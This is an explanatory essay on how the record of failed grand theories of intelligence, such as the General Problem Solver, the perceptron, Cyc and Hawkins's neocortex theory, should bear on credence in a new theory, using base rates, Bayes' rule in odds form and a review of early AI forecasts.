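# Should a history of failed grand theories lower one's credence in a new theory of general intelligence?

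## What does it mean for past failures to count against a new theory?

A grand theory of intelligence is a theory that one principle or architecture is enough to explain or build general intelligence. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and reason across the wide range of subjects people can master, rather than skill at a single task such as chess. Researchers have proposed grand theories since artificial intelligence became a field in the 1950s, and many of these researchers hoped for human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Several of the theories failed, so anyone who meets a new one has to decide how much those failures should lower their confidence in it.

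The problem usually comes up when someone presents a new theory of general intelligence, with a mechanism and some reasons to believe in it, and a listener replies that the field has heard this many times. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) answered this objection at the end of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which presents his own theory of the mind. He wrote that despite its "repeated failures", AI had not "dug itself in so deep that no possible new theory could dig itself out". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, describes a related view that today's projections are probably too optimistic because people repeatedly oversold AI in the past.

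These are different complaints. Yudkowsky was defending a theory, whereas the view Muehlhauser describes is about predictions of what AI will achieve and how soon. A listener can mistake one complaint for the other, which makes the reply sound stronger.

### Four claims behind one reply

"We have heard this before" can be aimed at any of four claims:

- The theory is true.
- A machine built on the theory will reach human level.
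- This will happen by a given date.
- Human-level AI is possible at all, by whatever route.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, similarly sort predictions about AI into timelines, scenarios (if such a machine exists, certain effects will follow), plans (whoever carries out this project will succeed) and statements about the field as a whole, including claims that AI is impossible. They separate these types because each rests on different arguments and they differ a good deal in reliability.

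An early prediction about computer chess missed its date by three decades, but it would have been wrong to conclude from the missed deadline that no machine could beat the world champion. In a 1957 talk, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, reported that one computer was already designing small electric motors from customers' specifications and another played a decent game of checkers. Based on this and the speed of research, he predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. No computer was champion in 1967. In 1984 a panel of experts still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,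 in 1997.

The same episode shows that a goal can be achievable even when a theory of how to achieve it is false. Simon had also predicted how computers would come to master chess, and the Los Angeles Times (2005) judged that prediction entirely wrong. The machine succeeded by a different method. A theory's failure rules out only the method it proposed, and other methods may still work.

A theory may be true even if the machines built on it fail. Yudkowsky gives the example of knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms, which is true but not enough to build one, because it doesn't specify which atoms to use or where to put them. In the same way, he argues, the abstract fact that neurons implement human intelligence does not explain human intelligence. How far this defends a grand theory depends on what its proponents promised. If they promised a principle sufficient for building a mind, a theory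 that is true but too unspecific to build from has failed. If they promised only to explain existing minds, the explanation may still be right even though the machine failed.

Past failures count least against the claim that general intelligence is possible at all, and careful writers separated that claim from claims about current methods from the start. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. He added that the imitation might run very slowly and that someone would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He also suspected that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer from any then in existence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known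 early critic of AI, worded his claims less carefully. His 1965 report often declares some task impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser points out that other passages make clear he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. Muehlhauser finds his criticism of those techniques largely correct, but Dreyfus's broader wording, read literally, extends a good argument about one family of methods to all of them.

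Evolution provides separate evidence about whether general intelligence is possible. Yudkowsky notes that evolution eventually produced it without planning, which shows that matter can be arranged to think. Extending this conclusion to computers still requires Shannon's premise that the brain is a machine, and the failure of a particular AI theory provides very little evidence about that premise.

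The claims are not wholly independent, though. If human-level AI is impossible, no machine built on the new theory will reach human level by any date, but a missed date doesn't settle whether human-level AI is possible. So nobody can consistently be more confident that such a machine will reach human level by a given date than that it ever will, or more confident that it ever will than that human-level AI is possible. A listener may well dismiss the theory while accepting that its goal is possible. They might be 95% confident that human-level AI is possible, 2% confident that this theory will lead to it, and less confident still that it will do so within ten years.

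### Credence, priors and base rates

Those percentages are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credences, as a first approximation, to betting. On this account, someone who has a credence of 0.02 in a theory and doesn't hate gambling should be willing to pay up to $2 for a ticket that pays $100 if the theory is true. The prior is the credence a person holds before considering the evidence under discussion, which here is the content of the new theory, meaning its mechanism, derivations, predictions and the results its author can show.

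The rules of probability do not determine what prior to give a new theory, and philosophers disagree about what else might. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the rules. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which for them means at least spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This is not much help with a new theory of intelligence, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "right" and "wrong", the prior is 1 in 2; if they are all the principles on which intelligence might conceivably rest, it is some tiny number, and the requirement of evenness gives no reason to prefer either list. A record of past cases is attractive because it offers a starting point that does not depend on this division, although it does depend on which cases are included.

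In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long the book would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from a comparable stage. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of no team that had finished in under seven years. Yet his own estimate, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on, and the book took another eight years.

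The first estimates came from the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details and mechanisms, such as how many chapters remain and how fast the finished ones went. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. The other curriculum teams are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that turned out a certain way, such as the 40% that failed. For theories of intelligence, the relevant base rate is the share that proved right.

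Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this one case a fluke. He argues for the outside view on general grounds, provided that the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. He treats the base rate as the prediction to make when one knows only a case's category, and as a starting point to adjust when one knows more. If all one knows about a woman is that she lives in New York, the best guess of her height is the average for women in the city. If one then learns that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, one guesses higher.

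A listener who says "we have heard this many times" is taking the outside view, while an author who answers "but look at how this one works" is taking the inside view. Dreyfus took the outside view in 1965, when he described what he saw as a near-universal pattern in AI of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with foresight, but also observe that people who argue this way seldom justify grouping their cases together. Kahneman advises considering the record first and the details second. His advice does not specify how far the details should move the estimate, so one needs a rule for that.

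### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 1 in 50 is odds of 1:49, and a credence of 1 in 5 is odds of 1:4. Odds of *a*:*b* convert back to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the theory is right than if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives it from the definition of conditional probability, then takes a very short form:

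**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, and one below 1 lowers them. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Updating odds* explains that evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 supports both sides equally, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that, because of past failures, a reader gives a new theory a 1 in 50 chance of being right. The reader then finds content in it that is ten times as probable in a right theory as in a wrong one. The odds rise from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of 10/59, or about 17%. A second reader gives the record less weight and starts at 1 in 5. The same content raises the odds from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 10/14, or about 71%.

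Two people can agree entirely about a new theory's content and give it the same weight, yet one thinks the theory is probably false and the other thinks it is probably true, because they disagree about what the history of failed theories shows. Arguing about the theory's mechanism would not resolve their disagreement.

It also follows that strong evidence can still leave someone with a low credence. The first listener's credence has risen more than eightfold and is still under one in five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives a similar example. In a population where 3% use heroin, a drug test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. Of 2,000 people, 60 are users, and 57 of them test positive, but so do 194 of the 1,940 non-users. The probability that someone who tests positive is a user is therefore only about 23%. The positive result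 has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, close to the 10 in the example above, and the final probability is again low because the starting probability was low.

The drug test also shows that the ratio depends as much on wrong theories as on right ones. Suppose nine in ten right theories would come with an elegant and persuasive exposition. If six in ten wrong theories would too, the ratio is only 1.5, and such an exposition raises a credence of 1 in 50 to about 3%.

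Past failures can affect the calculation in two ways. The share of past theories that proved right bears on the prior, and how often the wrong ones looked just as good when they were new bears on the likelihood ratio. Both uses are legitimate, but they require different facts. Someone who lowers the prior because earlier theories failed, and then lowers the likelihood ratio only because they failed, has counted the same fact twice.

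The rule also applies to the other claims, and it shows why failed theories are such weak evidence against the possibility of human-level AI. An early attempt was certain to fail if human-level AI is impossible, and still very likely to fail, say with a probability of 0.9, if it is possible but hard. The likelihood ratio for possible over impossible is then 0.9, so the failure lowers a 90% credence that human-level AI is possible to about 89%.

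How likely a new theory is to be true, then, depends on how low the record of past failures sets the prior and how large a likelihood ratio the theory's content can provide. The lower the prior, the larger the ratio has to be. A theory that starts at 1 in 5 needs a ratio of 4 to reach even odds, while one that starts at 1 in 50 needs a ratio of 49.

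## Which grand theories of intelligence failed, and in what sense?

How much past failures should lower credence in a new theory depends on what went wrong with each one. People call a theory of intelligence a failure when it has been proved wrong, when its supporters have moved on, or when nobody could yet build the machines it needed. Four cases show these outcomes: the General Problem Solver and the perceptron, both from the late 1950s; the Cyc project, which began in 1984; and Jeff Hawkins's theory of the neocortex, published in 2004 and still being developed.

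### The General Problem Solver and the symbol hypothesis

In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, could only prove theorems in elementary logic. They wanted GPS to handle many kinds of task with a few general methods, roughly as people do. In *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), who worked with Newell, quote his later description of GPS as an attempt to create both a general intelligent system and a theory of human problem solving.

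Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and chose an action that would reduce it. If that action was not yet possible, the program treated the obstacle as a smaller problem and applied the same method to it.

Take a puzzle with three pegs and two discs, where the small disc lies on top of the large one on the left peg. The player moves one disc at a time, may never put the large disc on the small one, and has to get both to the right peg. Means-ends analysis solves it like this:

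1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the left peg instead of the right. The action that would remove this difference is moving the large disc to the right peg.
2. That move is impossible because the small disc lies on top. Clearing it away becomes a subproblem. On the right peg it would still be in the way, so it goes to the middle.
3. The large disc can now move to the right peg.
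4. One difference remains, the small disc on the middle peg. Moving it to the right peg finishes the puzzle.

The same method applies to tasks that don't involve discs, with the programmer supplying the situations and actions for each new task. Laird and Rosenbloom apply it to a trip from Pittsburgh to California. A distance of more than 2,000 miles calls for a flight. To fly, the traveler needs a ticket and has to get to the airport, and each of these becomes a subproblem.

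GPS was meant to be general and to solve problems as people do, so it had to pass two tests. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) had already argued that a program can serve as a theory of behaviour because it makes precise predictions, such as which problems a solver running it will solve and how long each will take. They checked their programs against transcripts of people thinking aloud while solving problems.

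GPS solved a variety of puzzles, but the transcripts showed people doing things it could not. On logic problems, people would sketch a whole solution without the details, then go back and fill them in. Newell and Simon added this ability to a later version, but according to Laird and Rosenbloom, neither that version nor its successors switched between sketch and detail as easily as people did. In puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, people made many choices by applying separate pieces of knowledge whenever the situation fitted them, and these choices had little to do with the distance to the goal.

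Working on one difference at a time can also fail outright. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming gives many reasons why GPS is less general than it looks, including a problem known as the Sussman anomaly. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a program first puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it first puts B on C, A is left under both of them. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, but a program misses this if it finishes one part of the goal before starting on the other.

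The most damaging limit of GPS as a theory of *general* intelligence was that a programmer had to formulate every problem before it could start. For the trip to California, the programmer had to decide that tickets and location matter and the colour of the traveller's coat does not. GPS had no method for making that decision, which is a large part of what people do when they meet an unfamiliar problem. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that GPS had become "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles".

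Its means-ends analysis became a standard technique in planning programs, and its mismatch with human behaviour led Newell and Simon to production systems, which are collections of if-then rules, each applying when its condition holds. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career on the limitations that kept the early programs from becoming a wholly general theory of the mind. In his last decade he worked on a successor called Soar.

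Newell and Simon (1975) also made a broader claim that does not depend on GPS. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture published in 1976, they hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate an object, which means that the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the machine can then carry out.

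By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. They denied that there is a single "intelligence principle", but their hypothesis still counts as a grand theory because they named one architecture as sufficient. They called the hypothesis an empirical claim that could be false, and cited as evidence the growing range of tasks that AI programs could handle and the success of symbolic models in psychology.

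Failed programs can hardly refute the sufficiency claim, which is only that *some* organisation of symbols would work. The necessity claim is easier to test, since a generally intelligent machine without symbols would refute it. Neural networks look like candidates, because they work with numerical connection strengths and nobody writes symbols into them. A defender could reply that analysis will reveal symbols inside them, or that the zeros and ones in the computer's memory already are symbols. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* explains that the second reply reduces the hypothesis to the claim that intelligence can be digitised. It cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who remark that only a dualist or a mystic would then dispute sufficiency. This loose reading leaves the hypothesis nearly empty, while the strict one is still undecided. The research strategy that went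 with the hypothesis, in which people wrote the symbols and the rules by hand, has lost ground.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, took a different approach, in which the machine learns from examples. The US Navy unveiled his perceptron in 1958 as a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. According to IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt described it as a self-organised machine that can learn, and thought it would become the technology that most closely resembled the human brain. Later researchers used the name connectionism for the larger idea that intelligence can come from networks of simple units that adjust the strength of their connections as they learn.

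In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. It learns only from mistakes, adding each input to its weight when the output should have been 1 and subtracting it when the output should have been 0.

Suppose a perceptron with two inputs and a threshold of 0.5 has to learn OR, which means outputting 1 if at least one input is 1. Both weights start at 0. Given the inputs 1, 0, it computes a sum of 0 and wrongly outputs 0, so the weights become 1, 0. Given 0, 1, it makes the same mistake, and the weights become 1, 1. After that, every output is correct.

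Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gives the right answers, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections. The perceptron could therefore learn exactly the tasks for which such weights exist. For it to be the basis of a brain-like machine, those tasks would have to include the sorts of distinctions that people learn to make.

They do not include exclusive or, XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the same perceptron starts again from zero and tries to learn XOR, this happens:

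| Inputs | Sum | Answer | Right answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

After one round it is back where it began, and it will repeat the same steps forever. A different threshold would not help. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so *t* cannot be negative. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Their sum must then exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*. But the inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so *a* + *b* must not exceed *t*. No numbers satisfy all four conditions.

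Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. XOR is the smallest case of a more general problem they studied, deciding whether an odd number of points in an image are lit. Rosenblatt's machines had an extra layer of units, with fixed connections, between the image and the trainable weights. This layer can help, but Minsky and Papert proved that to solve the odd-number problem, at least one of its units must be connected to every point in the image. A machine that only combines small local observations therefore can't solve it.

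A network with two layers of trainable weights can compute XOR. One unit in the first layer computes OR, another computes AND, and an output unit produces 1 when the first is on and the second is off. In the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train such a network, because the perceptron rule gives no way to determine which first-layer units caused a wrong output. Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with several trainable layers would fail. They wrote that their intuition was that extending perceptrons in this way would be sterile, and that settling the matter was an important research problem.

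Most readers thought *Perceptrons* had settled the controversy over neural networks. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, describes the training of multilayer networks as the field's "reverse salient", the part of an advancing front that lags behind and holds up the rest. As the controversy ended, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to signal processing and the group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI, while Rosenblatt continued his work on neural networks until his death in 1971. Olazaran argues that the book's proofs left room for interpretation, and that the view that neural networks had to be abandoned prevailed because symbolic AI was by then an established field with its own funding and authority. Minsky later compared *Perceptrons* to the *Necronomicon*, the forbidden book of horror fiction, as a work that people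 cite but never read. Yuxi Liu opens *Reading Perceptron Book* with this remark and then reports on reading it.

The missing training method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation. This method replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small, calculable change in the final error. It works back from the output layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Networks trained this way can learn XOR and much harder tasks, but for another 25 years there was too little data and computing power for them to beat other methods widely. In 2012 a network with eight layers of trainable weights won the main image recognition competition by a large margin. The use of such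 many-layered networks is called deep learning, and today's leading AI systems are built from them.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that machines would remain stupid until they had common sense. In 1984 he launched Cyc, a project to write down millions of common-sense facts and rules by hand. He predicted that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would start to learn for itself by reading texts and running its own scientific experiments, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025).

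Lenat's idea was to encode knowledge as statements of logic and then find ways to combine them to reach conclusions, as Wolfram (2023) describes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*. In *Douglas Lenat*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat explains that a formal language such as predicate logic lets a mechanical procedure reach the same logical conclusions a person would. For example, from the statements that every mother is older than her child and that Ann is Ben's mother, the procedure derives that Ann is older than Ben.

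General rules greatly reduce the number of statements Cyc needs. Suppose it contains 10,000 statements that place living things in the biological classification. Keeping the groups separate could take about 100 million more, one for each pair, such as a statement that no mouse is a moose. A single rule could replace them all by stating that nothing belongs to two groups unless Cyc has information that one includes the other. The difficulty is then finding the right chain of statements quickly, since an argument can run to hundreds of steps and Cyc contains tens of millions of statements. Wolfram thinks Lenat at first saw this search as the main problem.

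Lenat's prediction gave the project an unusually clear test, since a system that began to teach itself would have confirmed the theory, whatever its other faults. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but according to Liu, the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly called imminent never came.

Cyc did find customers. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among the organisations that asked for its help, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. In 2016 a company called Lucid was trying to sell Cyc more widely. The Cleveland Clinic project shows how far Cyc was from learning for itself. It was meant to let doctors find patients for clinical studies by typing questions in English, and it involved adding new information to Cyc and building a new interface, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with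 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later became a Google Fellow, told Stanford Magazine that techniques that came from the project, such as ways to represent context and organise hierarchies, have affected most people's lives. In one of his last papers, Lenat argued for building a common-sense engine like Cyc into large language models. Liu concludes in *Cyc* that there is still no evidence that the system is generally intelligent, and that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. The secrecy also limits what anyone can learn from the failure, because outsiders could seldom examine how Cyc performed as it grew.

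### Hawkins's theory of the neocortex

In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, Jeff Hawkins argued that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, uses the same basic procedure for sight, touch and language. He took this idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who had noticed in the 1970s how alike the regions of the neocortex look. Hawkins also proposed what the procedure is, and claimed that people could build intelligent machines by copying it.

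In the 2004 version, the neocortex remembers sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next, as a listener expects the next note of a familiar tune. Its regions form a hierarchy in which higher regions send predictions down and lower regions send up the input that was not predicted. Hawkins revised the theory considerably in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In the revised version, the neocortex is made up of many thousands of small, repeating vertical units called cortical columns. Each column learns its own models of whole objects by tracking where on the object its input comes from. When someone grasps a cup without looking, the column for each fingertip receives input from only a small patch, which could belong to several objects. The columns combine these possibilities in a kind of vote, and only the cup fits them all.

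Hawkins's theory could succeed in two ways. Neuroscientists might find that cortical columns work as he describes, or engineers might build a machine on the same plan that learns across the whole range of human tasks.

An early critic in Skeptic made the familiar complaint that modelling the brain was nothing new, noting that a web search for "computational neuroscience" found over a hundred thousand pages. This shows that many people had the general idea, but not that any of them had tried this procedure. Nor is a theory's lack of novelty a reason to think it false.

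Numenta, the company Hawkins co-founded in 2005, turned the earlier version of the theory into software that learned sequences and spotted unusual events in streams of data. In 2024 it started the Thousand Brains Project, which develops an open-source system called Monty based on the newer version. In tests the team described in 2025, Monty learned to recognise household objects and their orientation by moving a sensor over them, though the team called the system's development nascent. Two decades after *On Intelligence*, no machine built on the theory comes near general intelligence, but no experiment has ruled the theory out.

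### Which failures count against a theory

Each of these theories combines several claims, and they met different fates:

| Claim | What happened to it | Weight against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Means-ends analysis is enough for general problem solving | It fell short of human problem solvers, and other systems absorbed the method | Strong |
| Physical symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence | Undecided on a strict reading | Slight |
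| Training one layer of weights is enough to recognise patterns as people do | Minsky and Papert refuted it | Conclusive |
| Networks of simple learning units can become intelligent | Most researchers abandoned it without a refutation, at a time when computers were far too weak to test it | Slight |
| A machine with enough hand-written common sense will start to learn for itself | It did not happen after four decades of work | Strong |
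| A machine that copies the procedure of the neocortex will be intelligent | Undecided | Slight |

A disappointing result counts against a theory only to the extent that a right theory would probably have done better by then. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that someone gives a theory a 10% chance of being right, and that a right theory would have had a 70% chance of visible success after the effort that went into Cyc. If a wrong theory could not have succeeded, failure was certain for a wrong theory and 30% likely for a right one, so failure lowers the 10% to about 3%. Now suppose the theory needs computers a million times faster than any in existence, so that even a right theory had only a 5% chance of success. Failure then lowers the 10% only to about 9.5%, so it is very little evidence about whether the theory is true, though it is a good deal of evidence about when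 the theory could work.

Theorists can always blame a failure on weak computers, and one way to check that explanation is to see whether results improve as resources grow. In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon judged brute-force search a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed, although they noted that nothing in theory ruled it out. Chess programs kept getting stronger as they searched more positions, and in 1997 Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million a second, beat Kasparov. Lack of computing power had been the obstacle. GPS fails this check because a faster machine searches a given puzzle more quickly, but the programmer still has to formulate the puzzle. Cyc also does poorly, since its store of knowledge grew for decades and it never began to teach itself.

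When researchers abandon a theory without refuting it, the evidence against it is harder to weigh because it depends on why they left. If they gave up after years of trying every promising variation, their departure provides much of the evidence that a formal refutation would. The neural network researchers of the 1960s, however, left partly because they had no way to train several layers, and Olazaran's history suggests that the standing of the rival approach also influenced them. Their departure suggested that progress would be slow, but it was weak evidence that the idea was wrong.

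A theory's record can look better than it is when later work absorbs parts of the theory. Simon (1992) rejected the picture of psychology as a series of schools that each destroy the one before. He pointed out that the if-then rules of his own school descend from the stimulus-response links of behaviourism, the view that psychology should explain behaviour without reference to inner mental processes. Behaviourism was still wrong about how much those links could explain. Similarly, the techniques that other programs took from GPS and Cyc show that the work was valuable, but not that either theory was *sufficient* for general intelligence. A count of failures should leave out Hawkins's theory and the strict reading of the symbol hypothesis, or list them as unresolved.

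### The approach that came back

A careful observer listing the failed grand theories of intelligence in 1975 would have included neural networks. In their lecture that year, Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific rivals as evidence for the symbol hypothesis. The rivals they discussed were behaviourism and Gestalt psychology, an older school that studied how people perceive wholes, and they did not mention neural networks in that discussion. The observer might well have listed neural networks again in 2000. Backpropagation had revived the field in the late 1980s, and neural networks were reading handwritten numbers on bank cheques, but many machine-learning researchers had since turned to methods with a firmer mathematical basis and better results on small datasets. Within about fifteen years, neural networks were producing the best results in AI.

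So a reasonable person can follow the best evidence of the day and still wrongly list a theory as a failure. On a list of perhaps ten or twenty theories, one such mistake matters a good deal, particularly if every other entry is a failure.

A sceptic can reply, with good reason, that the theory that came back differs from the one that failed. Rosenblatt's machine of 1960 had 400 light sensors and adjusted one layer of weights. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 used backpropagation to adjust some 60 million weights in eight layers, learning from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR still holds. If the original theory was that a single trainable layer is enough, it has not been revived.

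But in 1962 Rosenblatt also described networks with several trainable layers and experimented with a procedure for passing corrections backward through them, which he could not get to work well. He shared with the researchers of 2012 the central claim that a machine can acquire its abilities by adjusting connections between simple units in response to examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Symbolic AI researchers denied this claim, and most people thought it had failed in 1969. Had they thought that only single-layer machines had failed, they would have kept looking for a way to train larger ones.

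A sceptic who makes this reply must also apply the same standard to new theories. If changing the learning rule and the number of layers is enough to make a new theory, then the next theory proposed is new as well, and the sceptic cannot dismiss it as the same old idea. If the sceptic instead groups it with its ancestors because they share a broad idea, then neural networks were also one theory all along, and listing them was a mistake. The first standard still gives the sceptic an argument, because neural networks then contribute many failed versions and a few successful ones, so any given version starts with poor odds.

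The return of neural networks does not improve the prospects of every other failed theory equally. People remember this case because it is striking, and neither GPS nor Cyc has made a comparable return. The difference was partly visible at the time. A reader of *Perceptrons* in 1975 could have seen that the theorems did not cover networks with several trainable layers, that such networks could represent functions a single layer could not, and that they lacked a training method. The reader could not have been confident that anyone would find one, but had good reason to consider the approach unresolved.

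## How accurate have predictions about human-level AI been?

People who propose a grand theory of intelligence often also predict when machines will match humans. These dates are easier to check than the theories, so they account for much of AI's reputation for broken promises. Sceptics have predicted that machines would never do certain things, or would not do them for a long time, and some of those predictions have also failed.

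### The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon gave computers ten years to win the chess championship. He also said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, but he gave no date for this. Muehlhauser, who tracked down many early predictions to read them in context, finds it unclear exactly what Simon meant, but thinks he sounds as if he expected very general AI within a few decades.

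In 1959 the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year by which machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate for that machine was about 1994, give or take ten years. The machines he described differed slightly each time, but his estimate of the time remaining grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

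Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, though "may" makes the prediction a weak one. In 1967 he said he was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This prediction was wrong on any ordinary meaning of "a generation".

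In 1960 Simon made one of the most quoted predictions of the period, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". His next sentence lists work in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including handling objects in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that involve meeting people face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it even in a job that machines are also able to do. Simon evidently expected people to still have jobs in 1980, but he did not withdraw his claim about what machines would be capable of, and that claim was false in 1980.

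The other quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, though it could barely get along a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who put intelligent machines between four and four hundred years away. Muehlhauser found no record of either man giving such a range before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious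 than they were.

Even without these two quotations, it is clear that some early AI researchers were far too optimistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, which seemed plausible at the time. In 2006 McCarthy said that the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

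### The 1972 survey and the expert-systems boom

A few confident pioneers may not represent their field. The earliest survey Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of these, 27% said computers would show adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later (figures are rounded). Those 20 and 50 years ended in 1992 and 2022, so a majority probably chose too early a date. But nearly three-quarters rejected the kind of early date that Simon and Good are remembered for predicting.

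Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, this time for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a narrow task. One of the first, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks the promises made during this boom were mostly about useful commercial software, although people often describe the boom and the slump that followed as the second time AI failed to keep its promise.

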